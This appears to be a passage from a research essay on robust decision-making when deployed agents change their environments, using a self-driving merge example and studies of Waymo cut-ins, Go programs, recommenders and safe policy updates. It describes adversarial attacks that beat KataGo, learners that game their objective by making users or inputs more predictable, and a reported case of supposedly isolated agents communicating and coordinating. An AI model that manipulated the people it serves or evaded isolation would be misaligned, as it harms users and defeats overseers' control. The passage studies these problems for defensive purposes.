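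In Foster and Young's example, two players repeatedly show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Suppose A expects tails and so plays tails. If B predicts this, she plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise. But a rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her, and such a tie has probability zero if tastes vary continuously. Foster and Young prove that in games of this kind some player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use and however far ahead they look.

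This conclusion does not apply to the reflective-oracle result, because payoffs there cannot take arbitrary real values and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

Foster and Young's proof depends on each player wanting to outguess the other, but drivers don't need to outguess a car that always waits at a merge. It is clear from their incentives that drivers will cut in more often, but not how many will do so, because that depends on thresholds the old policy never tested. Foster and Young also point out that average behaviour can be regular even when players cannot predict each other's next move. This helps the car, because its expected reward depends only on the average rate of cut-ins.

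Incentives help predict the direction of a response, and sometimes its average size. These predictions are less reliable if people misunderstand how the agent behaves.

### Responses that appear only at scale

A pilot deployment can miss a response because too few people meet the agent often enough to learn how it behaves. Suppose a commuter passes ten merges a day and needs to see the car's behaviour 20 times before changing her own. This takes about 2,000 days if one car in a thousand is automated, but only 40 if one in twenty is. A year-long pilot with the smaller fleet would measure $q$ accurately and find no response.

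Researchers can create a high share of automated vehicles in a simulator. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 63 drivers passed through motorway junctions with four different shares of automated trucks. The researchers aimed to separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in the vehicles they were following, because adding trucks can change the average following distance even if nobody adapts. But a simulator is less suited to studying habits that people form over months of commuting.

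A better test is to deploy the full fleet in one town and wait. This takes time and exposes the town to the risk first, but it can reveal a response before the agent is in use everywhere. Designers therefore partly control the delay between pilot and response.

### Evidence from automated cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct field evidence. It compares drivers who cut in front of Waymo's automated cars with drivers who cut in front of nearby human drivers, using 25,906 short traffic recordings made by the Waymo cars.

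| Measure | In front of the Waymo | In front of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of the Waymo, although the very shortest gaps were less common there. Among cases in which the car behind was moving at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gaps still differed, at 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

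Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or they may have correctly judged that its reliable braking makes a shorter gap safe. The researchers take the larger speed difference between the two cars as support for exploitation. But the car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo and so was pulling away from it, which also makes a short gap safer. The data don't track the same drivers over time, so they can't show that anyone learned.

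Suppose a designer had used the human data to estimate the share of cut-ins with gaps under 10 m. An uncertainty set based only on sampling error would extend about 1.7 percentage points either side of 51.8%. The 68.0% for the Waymo, which may reflect a response to the vehicle, is far outside that range, but a moderately wide margin of 20 points would have contained it.

Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated car, and two more studies that also found closer following. They also cite Millard-Ball, who uses game theory to predict that road users will widely exploit a vehicle that always yields.

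Waymo has since changed its cars' behaviour. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars become disruptive. This fits the prediction that extreme politeness becomes a problem at scale, but Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting the cars.

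The evidence on pedestrians is anecdotal. One man told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it, because he had learned to expect the old policy. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the recorded cars as following conservative policies, so their measurements, like his expectations, may not apply to more assertive cars.

### Go programs and the worst case

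A robust, or maximin, policy seems to need no model of its opponents. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the policy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. Bell and colleagues note that if an opponent in such a game sees the agent's policy and plays a best response, only a maximin policy can be ratifiable.

The board game Go is a good test because its rules define every legal move, so a set containing all legal ways of playing contains every possible response. In theory, idealised versions of self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself, converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

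Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could query this copy but not inspect it. The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

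After the researchers blocked this trick, a second opponent learned to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both opponents lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo by reaching positions that it badly misjudges.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding examples of ring attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer.

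| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on example attacks, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on example attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the program beat all earlier attackers in the series, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Training defences against known attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computation needed to find the attacks. But the separately trained attacker had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat 81% of the time, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring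 of stones.

No model of Go was missing here. The failure was in the search for the worst case. If $\mathcal P$ contains all the opponents that the rules allow and $\mathcal Q$ only those that training effectively covers, then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal Q}R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)$$

so the floor calculated from training can be too high. The attackers were inside $\mathcal P$ but outside $\mathcal Q$. Ordinary playing strength does not reveal the difference. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched in direct play at a card game were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one such training run per agent.

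Outside games there is usually no rulebook, and preparing for the worst conceivable opponent may not help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained adversaries in a game where agents must cooperate to collect coins. An unrestricted adversary collected none, which reduced every agent's reward to zero and left the researchers with no information about the agents' particular weaknesses. They found more informative failures when they required adversaries to play rationally, although that requirement is itself a model of the other players. In a cooking game, for example, one agent relied on its partner moving around it clockwise.

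### Where the argument applies

The argument is strongest for a fixed policy that outsiders can easily test many times and whose mistakes benefit them. KataGo is the clearest case, since attackers could practise on a copy for as long as they liked. In such deployments, the search for weaknesses matters most. It can succeed even against an agent whose uncertainty set contains every possible response, if the designers only approximate the worst case.

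For self-driving cars on public roads, the most important premises are that the data came from other policies and that optimisation moved away from those policies. Together, these premises are enough to discredit an interval based on sampling error. They do not show that people's responses will exceed a margin chosen to allow for them, and the Waymo data suggest that a moderate margin might be enough. The complexity of other people matters less for a robust agent than for a Bayesian one, whose prior has to include the real response.

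The argument is weak if the new policy is close to one that people have already had time to learn, and it does not apply if nobody adapts to the agent. Wear in a machine part can still take the environment outside the set, but it is not directed at the agent's weaknesses.

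## Whether capable agents necessarily change their environments beyond their models

People who exploit an agent respond to its weaknesses. A broader claim is that agents also change their environments through their strengths, and that more capable agents change them more, until the environments no longer resemble anything the agents trained for.

In one sense, the claim is trivial, because every action changes the state. But an ordinary kernel already covers such changes, so the claim is interesting only if it concerns the kernel itself. Let $\pi_c$ be the policy found by an agent of capability $c$, where capability means skill at finding policies with high reward. The claim is then that

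$$P(\pi_c)\notin\mathcal P\quad\text{once } c \text{ is large enough,}$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the kernel after the environment has responded and $\mathcal P$ is the uncertainty set from training. This might hold necessarily, in every environment. It might hold usually, in the places where people deploy agents. Or it might hold when training rewards the agent for changing its environment.

Capable agents do not necessarily change their environments beyond their models. If drivers can't tell the car from any other, $q$ stays at 0.2 however skilled the car is. When drivers do respond, skill can keep the kernel inside the uncertainty set. Suppose $q=0.2+0.4\theta$, where $\theta$ is the fraction of merges at which the car waits. A planner that ignores the response always waits, which raises $q$ to 0.6. A better planner waits at a quarter of its merges, so $q$ is 0.3, still within the pilot's interval.

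A car's capability affects drivers only through its policy and the number of cars that follow that policy. If a sophisticated car and a crude one wait equally often, they face the same $q$.

### An agent inside a larger world

One argument for the claim starts from embedded agency, the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Under the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, the world is also always bigger than the agent, so the agent can't learn a final solution and does better to keep adapting.

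*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by representing the agent as a finite program running inside a larger computation. One example of such a computation is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which the same rule updates every cell from its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so in principle it could contain an agent. The agent's memory would occupy finitely many cells, and some patterns of behaviour would be beyond its capacity however large it was.

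But the rule of the grid never changes, whatever the agent does. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent faces a fixed process that it can only partly observe. The kernel seems to the agent to change because of cells it can't see, just as the car's $q$ rose because its state left out what drivers remembered. An embedded agent's model is therefore always incomplete, but the kernel can still stay in the uncertainty set, because a set can allow for whatever the model omits. The result also doesn't show that capability makes the problem worse, since a larger agent can represent more of the world.

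The paper's stronger theorem, that an agent does worse if it stops learning, applies to agents with a particular goal. They maximise interactivity,

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, either from nothing or given its past. The agent scores well if its behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. Once it has learned to predict its current behaviour, it has to do something new, so it creates its own nonstationarity.

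In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so all the change came from its own policy. Policies built from purely linear layers kept changing in learnable ways, and deeper ones scored much higher. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure. In the linear networks, greater capacity therefore produced more change, but the researchers had rewarded the agent for that change.

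### Many copies acting at once

A single car has little effect on drivers' habits, but a software update can change thousands of cars overnight. Suppose $C$ manufacturers have equal shares of the automated cars on the road, and drivers can't tell the makes apart. Drivers then respond to the average waiting rate $\bar\theta$, so $q=0.2+0.4\bar\theta$. If each manufacturer chooses the best rate for its own cars and accounts for its own influence on drivers, they all settle on

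$$\theta=\frac{C}{2(C+1)}$$

| Manufacturers | Waiting rate | $q$ | Reward per merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.616 |
| Very many | 50% | 0.40 | 0.600 |

With four manufacturers, none can move $q$ by more than 0.1 on its own, but together they push it outside the pilot's interval, which a sole manufacturer would not do. Each of the four bears only part of the loss when drivers become pushier, so they all wait too often. The environment can therefore leave the set even when each agent has little influence on it.

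Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, prove the general version for firms that share a population equally. As the number of firms grows, their joint behaviour approaches a performatively stable point. If they collude, their influence adds up and they choose the performatively optimal point, as a monopoly would. Copies of one agent under a single owner resemble the monopoly if the owner plans for the whole fleet, and the many small firms if each copy plans as though it were alone.

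### When training rewards the change

An agent may also change its environment because doing so improves its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable.

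They distinguish whether such an incentive is present, revealed, or pursued. It is present if changing the inputs would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would learn to make the change given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner makes the change. A designer who sees no manipulation can't tell whether the incentive is absent or hidden by the training method.

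Their first test is a prediction problem with two random targets, each with mean zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target's variance drops to zero at the next step. If both variances start at 1, honest predictions give an expected total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first target at every step adds about 0.25 to its expected error and removes the second target's error, for a total of about 1.25.

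Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, so the later benefit doesn't affect the adjustment. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. Learners that had made their own future easier had lower errors and were more likely to be copied. In large populations, learners often failed the test, although the performance measure was the same.

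In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the agent would consider only the present reward and always defect, but population-based training again led many agents to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. A Q-learner usually repeats its last action, so most of the rewards it records for cooperating come from rounds that follow cooperation and therefore include the extra 1.

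The same thing could happen at the merge. With the courteous drivers, for whom $q=0.6-0.5\theta$, retraining on current data leaves the car on the detour, earning 0.6. But suppose these drivers take a month to adapt, and the manufacturer tries several versions in different towns for a year and keeps the one that earns most. A version that always waits earns 0.4 in the first month and 0.9 afterwards, so it wins with an average of about 0.86. The manufacturer has then selected a version that changes the drivers, even though no version planned to change them.

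### The recommender experiments

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic. Users became more loyal to the service if they liked the top article and less loyal if they didn't.

Over 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift only above 60% accuracy, and less shift at lower accuracy.

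The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive, which would support a link between capability and change. The link is hard to establish from these data because the shift itself raises accuracy by making the audience more uniform and so easier to predict. The researchers also built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strongly real readers respond.

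One tested remedy is context swapping, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline level in most versions of both simple tests, but it didn't work well in the recommender.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) later penalised recommenders directly for changing users' preferences. It trained them on simulated users and scored their recommendations by three sets of preferences.

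| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Recommender with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after its influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had created and scored badly on the other two measures. The penalty lowered the first score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two. The pattern was similar when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users.

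The penalty needs a standard for acceptable change, and users' original preferences are not always the right one. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to change people's preferences differs from rewarding it for preserving them. People can change their minds because of good arguments, and a recommender should not try to prevent that.

These results suggest that leaving the uncertainty set need not harm the agent's own reward. If the manufacturer's designers had planned for the courteous drivers, with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.7, always waiting would have had a floor of 0.3. Once the drivers adapt, $q$ falls to 0.1, outside the set, and the car earns 0.9. An agent selected for changing its environment tends to change it in its own favour, so its reward may stay well above the floor. The harm is to whatever the reward leaves out, such as what users wanted before they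 used the recommender.

### Measuring how much an agent can change

The main arguments against the claim are that capable agents can predict their own effects and that many agents have little leverage. Performative power measures that leverage. Hardt and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{PP}=\max_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[d(z_i,z_i^{f})\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $z_i$ is person $i$'s present behaviour, $z_i^{f}$ is what that behaviour would be if the firm took action $f$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. The maximum is over a chosen set $\mathcal F$ of possible actions. Performative power is thus the largest average change the firm could cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an investigator can use it to predict what a platform could do or to assess what it has already done.

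For the merge, let $z_i$ be the probability that driver $i$ cuts in. The change in $q$ can't exceed the average change across drivers, so it is at most $\mathrm{PP}$. An interval around the measured $q$ therefore contains the response to every policy in $\mathcal F$ if its radius is at least the measurement error plus $\mathrm{PP}$. Suppose the car takes the detour and only one driver in twenty can recognise it. The probability that each of these drivers cuts in would change by up to 0.4, so $\mathrm{PP}$ is 0.02. Extending the pilot's interval to 0.08–0.32 then covers any response, and the floor for waiting falls only from 0.7 to 0.68. If every driver recognises the car, $\mathrm{PP}$ is 0.4 and the interval has to run from 0 to 0.7.

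Low power also limits what an agent can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that the loss of a model fitted to past data exceeds that of the performatively optimal model by at most $4L\cdot\mathrm{PP}$, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with people's behaviour. For the car that few drivers recognise, the bound is 0.08 per merge, but the actual shortfall is zero because always waiting remains the best policy.

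In their model of people who adapt to get a favourable decision, a firm's power is limited by how much more people value its service than their alternatives. Competition can reduce this power further. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero in equilibrium, because people leave a firm that demands more than its rival. Drivers at a merge, however, can't choose which car they meet.

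The field measurements come mainly from search engines. Hardt and colleagues reuse a 2015 study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the click rate in second position. This increase is a lower bound on performative power, because the search engine could take other actions with larger effects.

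In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recorded about 57,000 searches over five months by more than 80 people who had installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Combining the move with advertisements or shopping boxes cut them by 66%. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but the estimate was less precise because participants rarely used it.

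The experiment addresses a question from the European Commission's case against Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. It also shows that a system can influence many people without being very capable. Swapping two search results takes no intelligence, but it changes behaviour because so many people rely on the order of results. A far more capable agent that nobody relied on would not have this effect.

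These figures are only indirect evidence that kernels change. In a Markov decision process, the arrangement of results is an action and the click is part of the next state, so a fixed kernel can describe a user who clicks less on lower results. The kernel would change if users learned to distrust the top result after months of poor rankings, but randomly rearranging the results of individual searches was not designed to measure that.

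### Other agents and slow institutions

Estimates of leverage usually assume that the designers know who can influence whom, but a 2026 incident shows how that assumption can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation, all meant to be isolated from one another, had been communicating and had together achieved things they could not have achieved alone. A designer who had measured the influence of one isolated agent would have underestimated the group's. The incident shows that the assumption can fail with current agents, but not how often it does.

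*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect slower change in society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider advanced AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as a source of stability, though one in need of serious reform.

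Their article sets out a position and a research agenda, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. If they are right, designers will often have time to observe a response before it is complete. But slow change can still be large. If drivers took ten years to raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6, a set fixed at the start would still fail, only later. Institutions may also offer little protection where an agent deals mainly with other agents, which can adapt to one another much faster than organisations do.

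### The conditions under which the claim holds

For a set of radius $w$ around the environment of an earlier policy $\pi_0$, with measurement error $e$, the response to a new policy can leave the set only if

$$L\,\|\pi-\pi_0\|\;>\;w-e$$

where $L$ is the environment's sensitivity. The number of copies and their prominence raise $L$. Capability matters mainly through $\|\pi-\pi_0\|$, because a stronger optimiser can find good policies further from those that produced the data. A capable agent with little reach may never leave its set, and a simple one that millions of people rely on may leave it easily. Whether capable agents usually leave their sets therefore has no single answer, since it depends on how they are deployed and how wide the sets are.

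The claim is best supported when training or selection rewards the change. The policy must also have enough influence to change the environment, and the agent, or the version that caused the change, must benefit before the designers decide which versions to keep. Capability helps the agent find and exploit this opportunity. However, the evidence comes from small simulations in which the researchers knew the incentive was present.

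An agent can also leave its uncertainty set without gaining from it. The car does this when it ignores how drivers respond and so always waits. Its reward then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which shows the designers that something is wrong. When the agent benefits from the change, its reward rises instead, so designers who watch only the reward would mistake the recommender that scored 7.49 for a success. They also need to measure its effects on people.

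## Adapting a cautious policy safely after deployment

A car that never updates its policy loses its guarantee once $q$ leaves the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. A car that does update can follow the change, but it has to act on a few weeks of data, and drivers may respond to the new policy too. Designers have several ways to limit the risk of an update, but most were developed for drift and can fail when the update itself causes the next change.

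### Re-centring the set on recent data

The simplest method is to keep estimating $q$ after deployment and move the uncertainty set with the estimate. Iten and colleagues prove how wide such a set has to be. If a model learns from episodes $m$ to $n-1$, its error in episode $n$ is, with high probability, at most

$$\beta\,\sigma+\xi\sum_{s=m}^{n-1}\|f_{s+1}-f_s\|$$

where $f_s$ describes the true dynamics in episode $s$. The first term is the usual margin for limited data. The second is the total drift over those episodes times a factor $\xi$ that grows with their number. Iten and colleagues use the bound in an optimistic planner, but a cautious one could use it to set a radius.

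Suppose $q$ moves by at most 0.05 a month and a car waits at all 42 of its monthly merges. If the car averages its last $n$ merges, the 95% margin is about $1.36/\sqrt n$ for sampling error plus $0.0006\,n$ for drift. The total is smallest, at 0.195, when the car uses 109 merges, or about two and a half months of data, so one car can never get back to the pilot's margin of 0.1. With an estimate of 0.2, the upper end of its interval is 0.395, so it only just keeps waiting. A fleet of 100 cars that pooled its data could reduce the margin to 0.042.

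The agent must also be able to use a new uncertainty set without long retraining. Herremans and colleagues' method allows this because the designer chooses the set's radius at run time. But the method has no formal guarantee, because it evaluates disturbed states using values the agent learned in the undisturbed environment. It also has to stop looking ahead where its learned models' predictions differ. Without that precaution, it did worse on a simulated robot arm than the agent it was meant to improve.

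### Testing each update against the current policy

Safe policy improvement adds a test before every update. The designers keep the current policy unless the data show, with high confidence, that a candidate is better. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a version that chooses the candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another, because a policy chosen for its results on some data will tend to look too good on the same data. The candidate passes if

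$$\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\omega)-z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}>0$$

where $\omega$ is the current policy, $\hat V$ is estimated value, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the difference and $z$ sets the confidence level. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the error rate stayed at or below 5%.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate $N$ answers and return the one with the highest score. The rule chooses an $N$ above 1 only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. With little data, it may choose a smaller $N$ than is best, but this caution disappears as data accumulate.

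Confirming a small improvement takes a lot of data. If waiting yields an average reward of 0.7 and the detour is known to yield 0.6, the margin of a one-sided 95% bound shrinks to the size of the 0.1 gain after about 150 observations of waiting. If waiting yields 0.62, this takes about 3,700 observations, or more than seven years for one car. By then, the early observations are poor evidence about current traffic.

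Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extend the test to drift by comparing forecasts. Their method, SPIN, has four steps:

1. Reweight the recorded episodes to estimate how well a policy would have done in each one.
2. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the forecast by repeatedly flipping the signs of the trend's errors at random and refitting it.
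4. Choose the candidate with the highest lower bound, then adopt it only if, on separate data, its lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound.

Suppose waiting earned 0.75, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66 in four successive months. The average is 0.705, so a test that ignores drift would favour waiting over the detour. Extending the trend gives 0.57 three months later, so SPIN would not switch to waiting for that month.

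Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the existing one, against a target of 5%, with the average improvement in brackets.

| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
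| Safety test that ignores drift | 0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

The test that ignores drift failed most often when change was slow, because its estimates were precise but wrong. Fast change made them so noisy that few candidates passed. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded its target at the higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and it tightens them by reusing data from earlier tests, so successive tests are not fully independent.

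SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, without jumps. A limit on how fast the transition probabilities change would not be enough, because with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, a total shift of 0.01 in next-state probabilities per episode can still change a policy's return by 0.9. Chandak and colleagues also assume that the agent's past actions do not cause the environment to change.

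### Relaxing pessimism gradually

An agent trained offline to be pessimistic must eventually become less so, or it will never find out whether unfamiliar actions have become worthwhile. But its pessimism can persist after online learning begins. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares agents that kept their offline value estimates with agents that started new ones online. The old estimates stayed too low throughout fine-tuning, while the new ones rose quickly and were more accurate.

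Relaxing a policy's caution all at once is dangerous too. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) trained agents offline on simulated robots and then fine-tuned them with SAC, a standard online algorithm. In two of three tasks, performance fell to a near-random level before it recovered. Algorithms that stayed conservative mostly avoided the drop but learned slowly. One cause of the drop is that offline pessimism lowers value estimates only for states in the data. When the agent reaches a new state whose estimated value is too high, it starts to seek that state out.

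Automatic Jump Start hands control from the cautious policy to the fine-tuned policy in stages. The cautious policy begins each episode, and the fine-tuned policy takes over for the last few steps, where a mistake has little time to do harm. The handover moves earlier only when estimates from recent data support it. In nine combinations of task and dataset, with 15 runs of each, the method improved about as much as SAC, with much smaller drops in performance. On one task, when the offline policy was already close to optimal, the fine-tuned policy came to control fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps.

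Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their agents in the same environment that had produced the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with changed gravity, friction, noise and rewards. In its opening experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic when it changed. Its method therefore trains a range of policies offline and learns online which to use in each state.

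The method averaged 77.3 across 12 changed settings, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The next-best method in the main comparison learned online from scratch and scored 59.4. The three that started from ordinary offline training averaged between 40 and 45, so starting from poorly suited training was worse than learning from scratch. However, the method's performance still dipped early in fine-tuning, and each setting changed only once and then stayed fixed.

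### Adjusting the margin to observed errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin according to the sizes of past prediction errors, and adaptive versions keep correcting it. One version updates the margin $w_t$ after each observation:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,(m_t-\alpha)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the observation fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\eta$ is a step size.

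Suppose a fleet measures $q$ every week, with an estimate of 0.2, a margin of 0.1, a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of $\eta=0.1$. Each miss raises the margin by 0.095, and each hit lowers it by 0.005. If $q$ jumps to 0.5, the first miss raises the interval's upper end from 0.3 to 0.395 and the second raises it to 0.49, so the fleet switches to the detour after two misses.

Adding up the updates gives a guarantee:

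$$\text{misses in }T\text{ weeks}=\alpha T+\frac{w_{T+1}-w_1}{\eta}$$

Since $q$ can never be more than 0.8 from the estimate, the margin never exceeds 0.895, and the number of misses is at most $0.05\,T+8$. This bound holds however $q$ changes, even if drivers are responding to the car. But it allows up to ten misses in the first year, and it doesn't limit their size or prevent them from all coming in a row. The rule also needs observations, so the margin stops updating once the whole fleet takes the detour. A few cars have to keep waiting at merges to supply data.

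### Online learning and robust optimality

Wang and Si's result that learning can make an agent robust has a short proof. Let $\alpha_p$ be the best long-run average reward under kernel $p$. A policy whose regret grows more slowly than time earns $\alpha_p$ under each kernel $p$ in the set, so its worst case is the lowest of these values. No policy can guarantee more, because none can exceed that value under the kernel that attains it. The agent doesn't have to identify the worst kernel beforehand.

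Early losses don't affect a long-run average, however. Suppose the car doesn't know what the detour earns and tries it at $\sqrt T$ of its first $T$ merges, losing 0.1 each time. It loses 10 in its first 10,000 merges and 100 in its first million, so its total loss grows without limit even though its average loss per merge shrinks towards zero. Wang and Si measure this total by comparing the agent's rewards with the worst-case average, and show that even a policy with an optimal long-run average can do arbitrarily badly by this measure.

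Their remedy alternates exploitation with learning in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, the agent follows the best policy for the worst kernel. After every step, it divides the probability of the observed transitions under a mixture of other kernels by their probability under the worst kernel. If this ratio reaches $1/\rho$, or if a transition occurs that is impossible under the worst kernel, the agent rejects that kernel and switches to ordinary online learning until the epoch ends.

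The probability of ever wrongly rejecting the worst kernel is at most $\rho$, while the expected time to detect a different kernel grows only with $\log(1/\rho)$. Suppose the worst kernel has $q=0.3$ and the real $q$ is 0.1. A test designed for this alternative needs about 40 merges with $\rho=0.01$ and about 79 with $\rho=0.0001$, so making the bound on false alarms a hundred times smaller only about doubles the detection time.

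This is why the early loss stays bounded. In epoch $j$, which lasts $2^j$ steps, Wang and Si set $\rho=2^{-\zeta j}$ with $\zeta>1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a false alarm costs at most $2^j$, so its expected cost is at most $2^{(1-\zeta)j}$, and these costs have a finite sum over all epochs. With $\zeta=2$, the total shortfall below the worst-case average is in the long run at most

$$\tfrac43\,S+1$$

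where $S$ is the difference in expected total reward between the best and worst starting states. The theorem requires a single worst kernel and some technical conditions on how the states connect. Like the result on regret, it holds only if the real kernel stays fixed.

### Falling back on a safe policy or a person

A deployed car can still use a similar test to detect that $q$ has risen above its interval. If the rise is from 0.3 to 0.5 and happens as the test begins, a test designed for that rise needs about 53 merges on average to detect it, with at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. By then, the car has lost about 5 by waiting instead of taking the detour. It can switch to the detour while the designers investigate.

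The fallback can also apply case by case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* lets a policy abstain in some cases and uses the baseline policy for those. A remote operator could also serve as the fallback at difficult merges, if there is time to ask.

A fallback is safe only while its own guarantee holds. The detour is safe while it earns 0.6, but not if congestion cuts its reward to 0.3. Drivers also respond to the fallback. If the fleet takes the detour for months, $q$ drops back to 0.2, and designers who treat this as proof that the danger has passed will return the cars to the original route, where they will face the same problem.

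### Mistakes that cannot be undone

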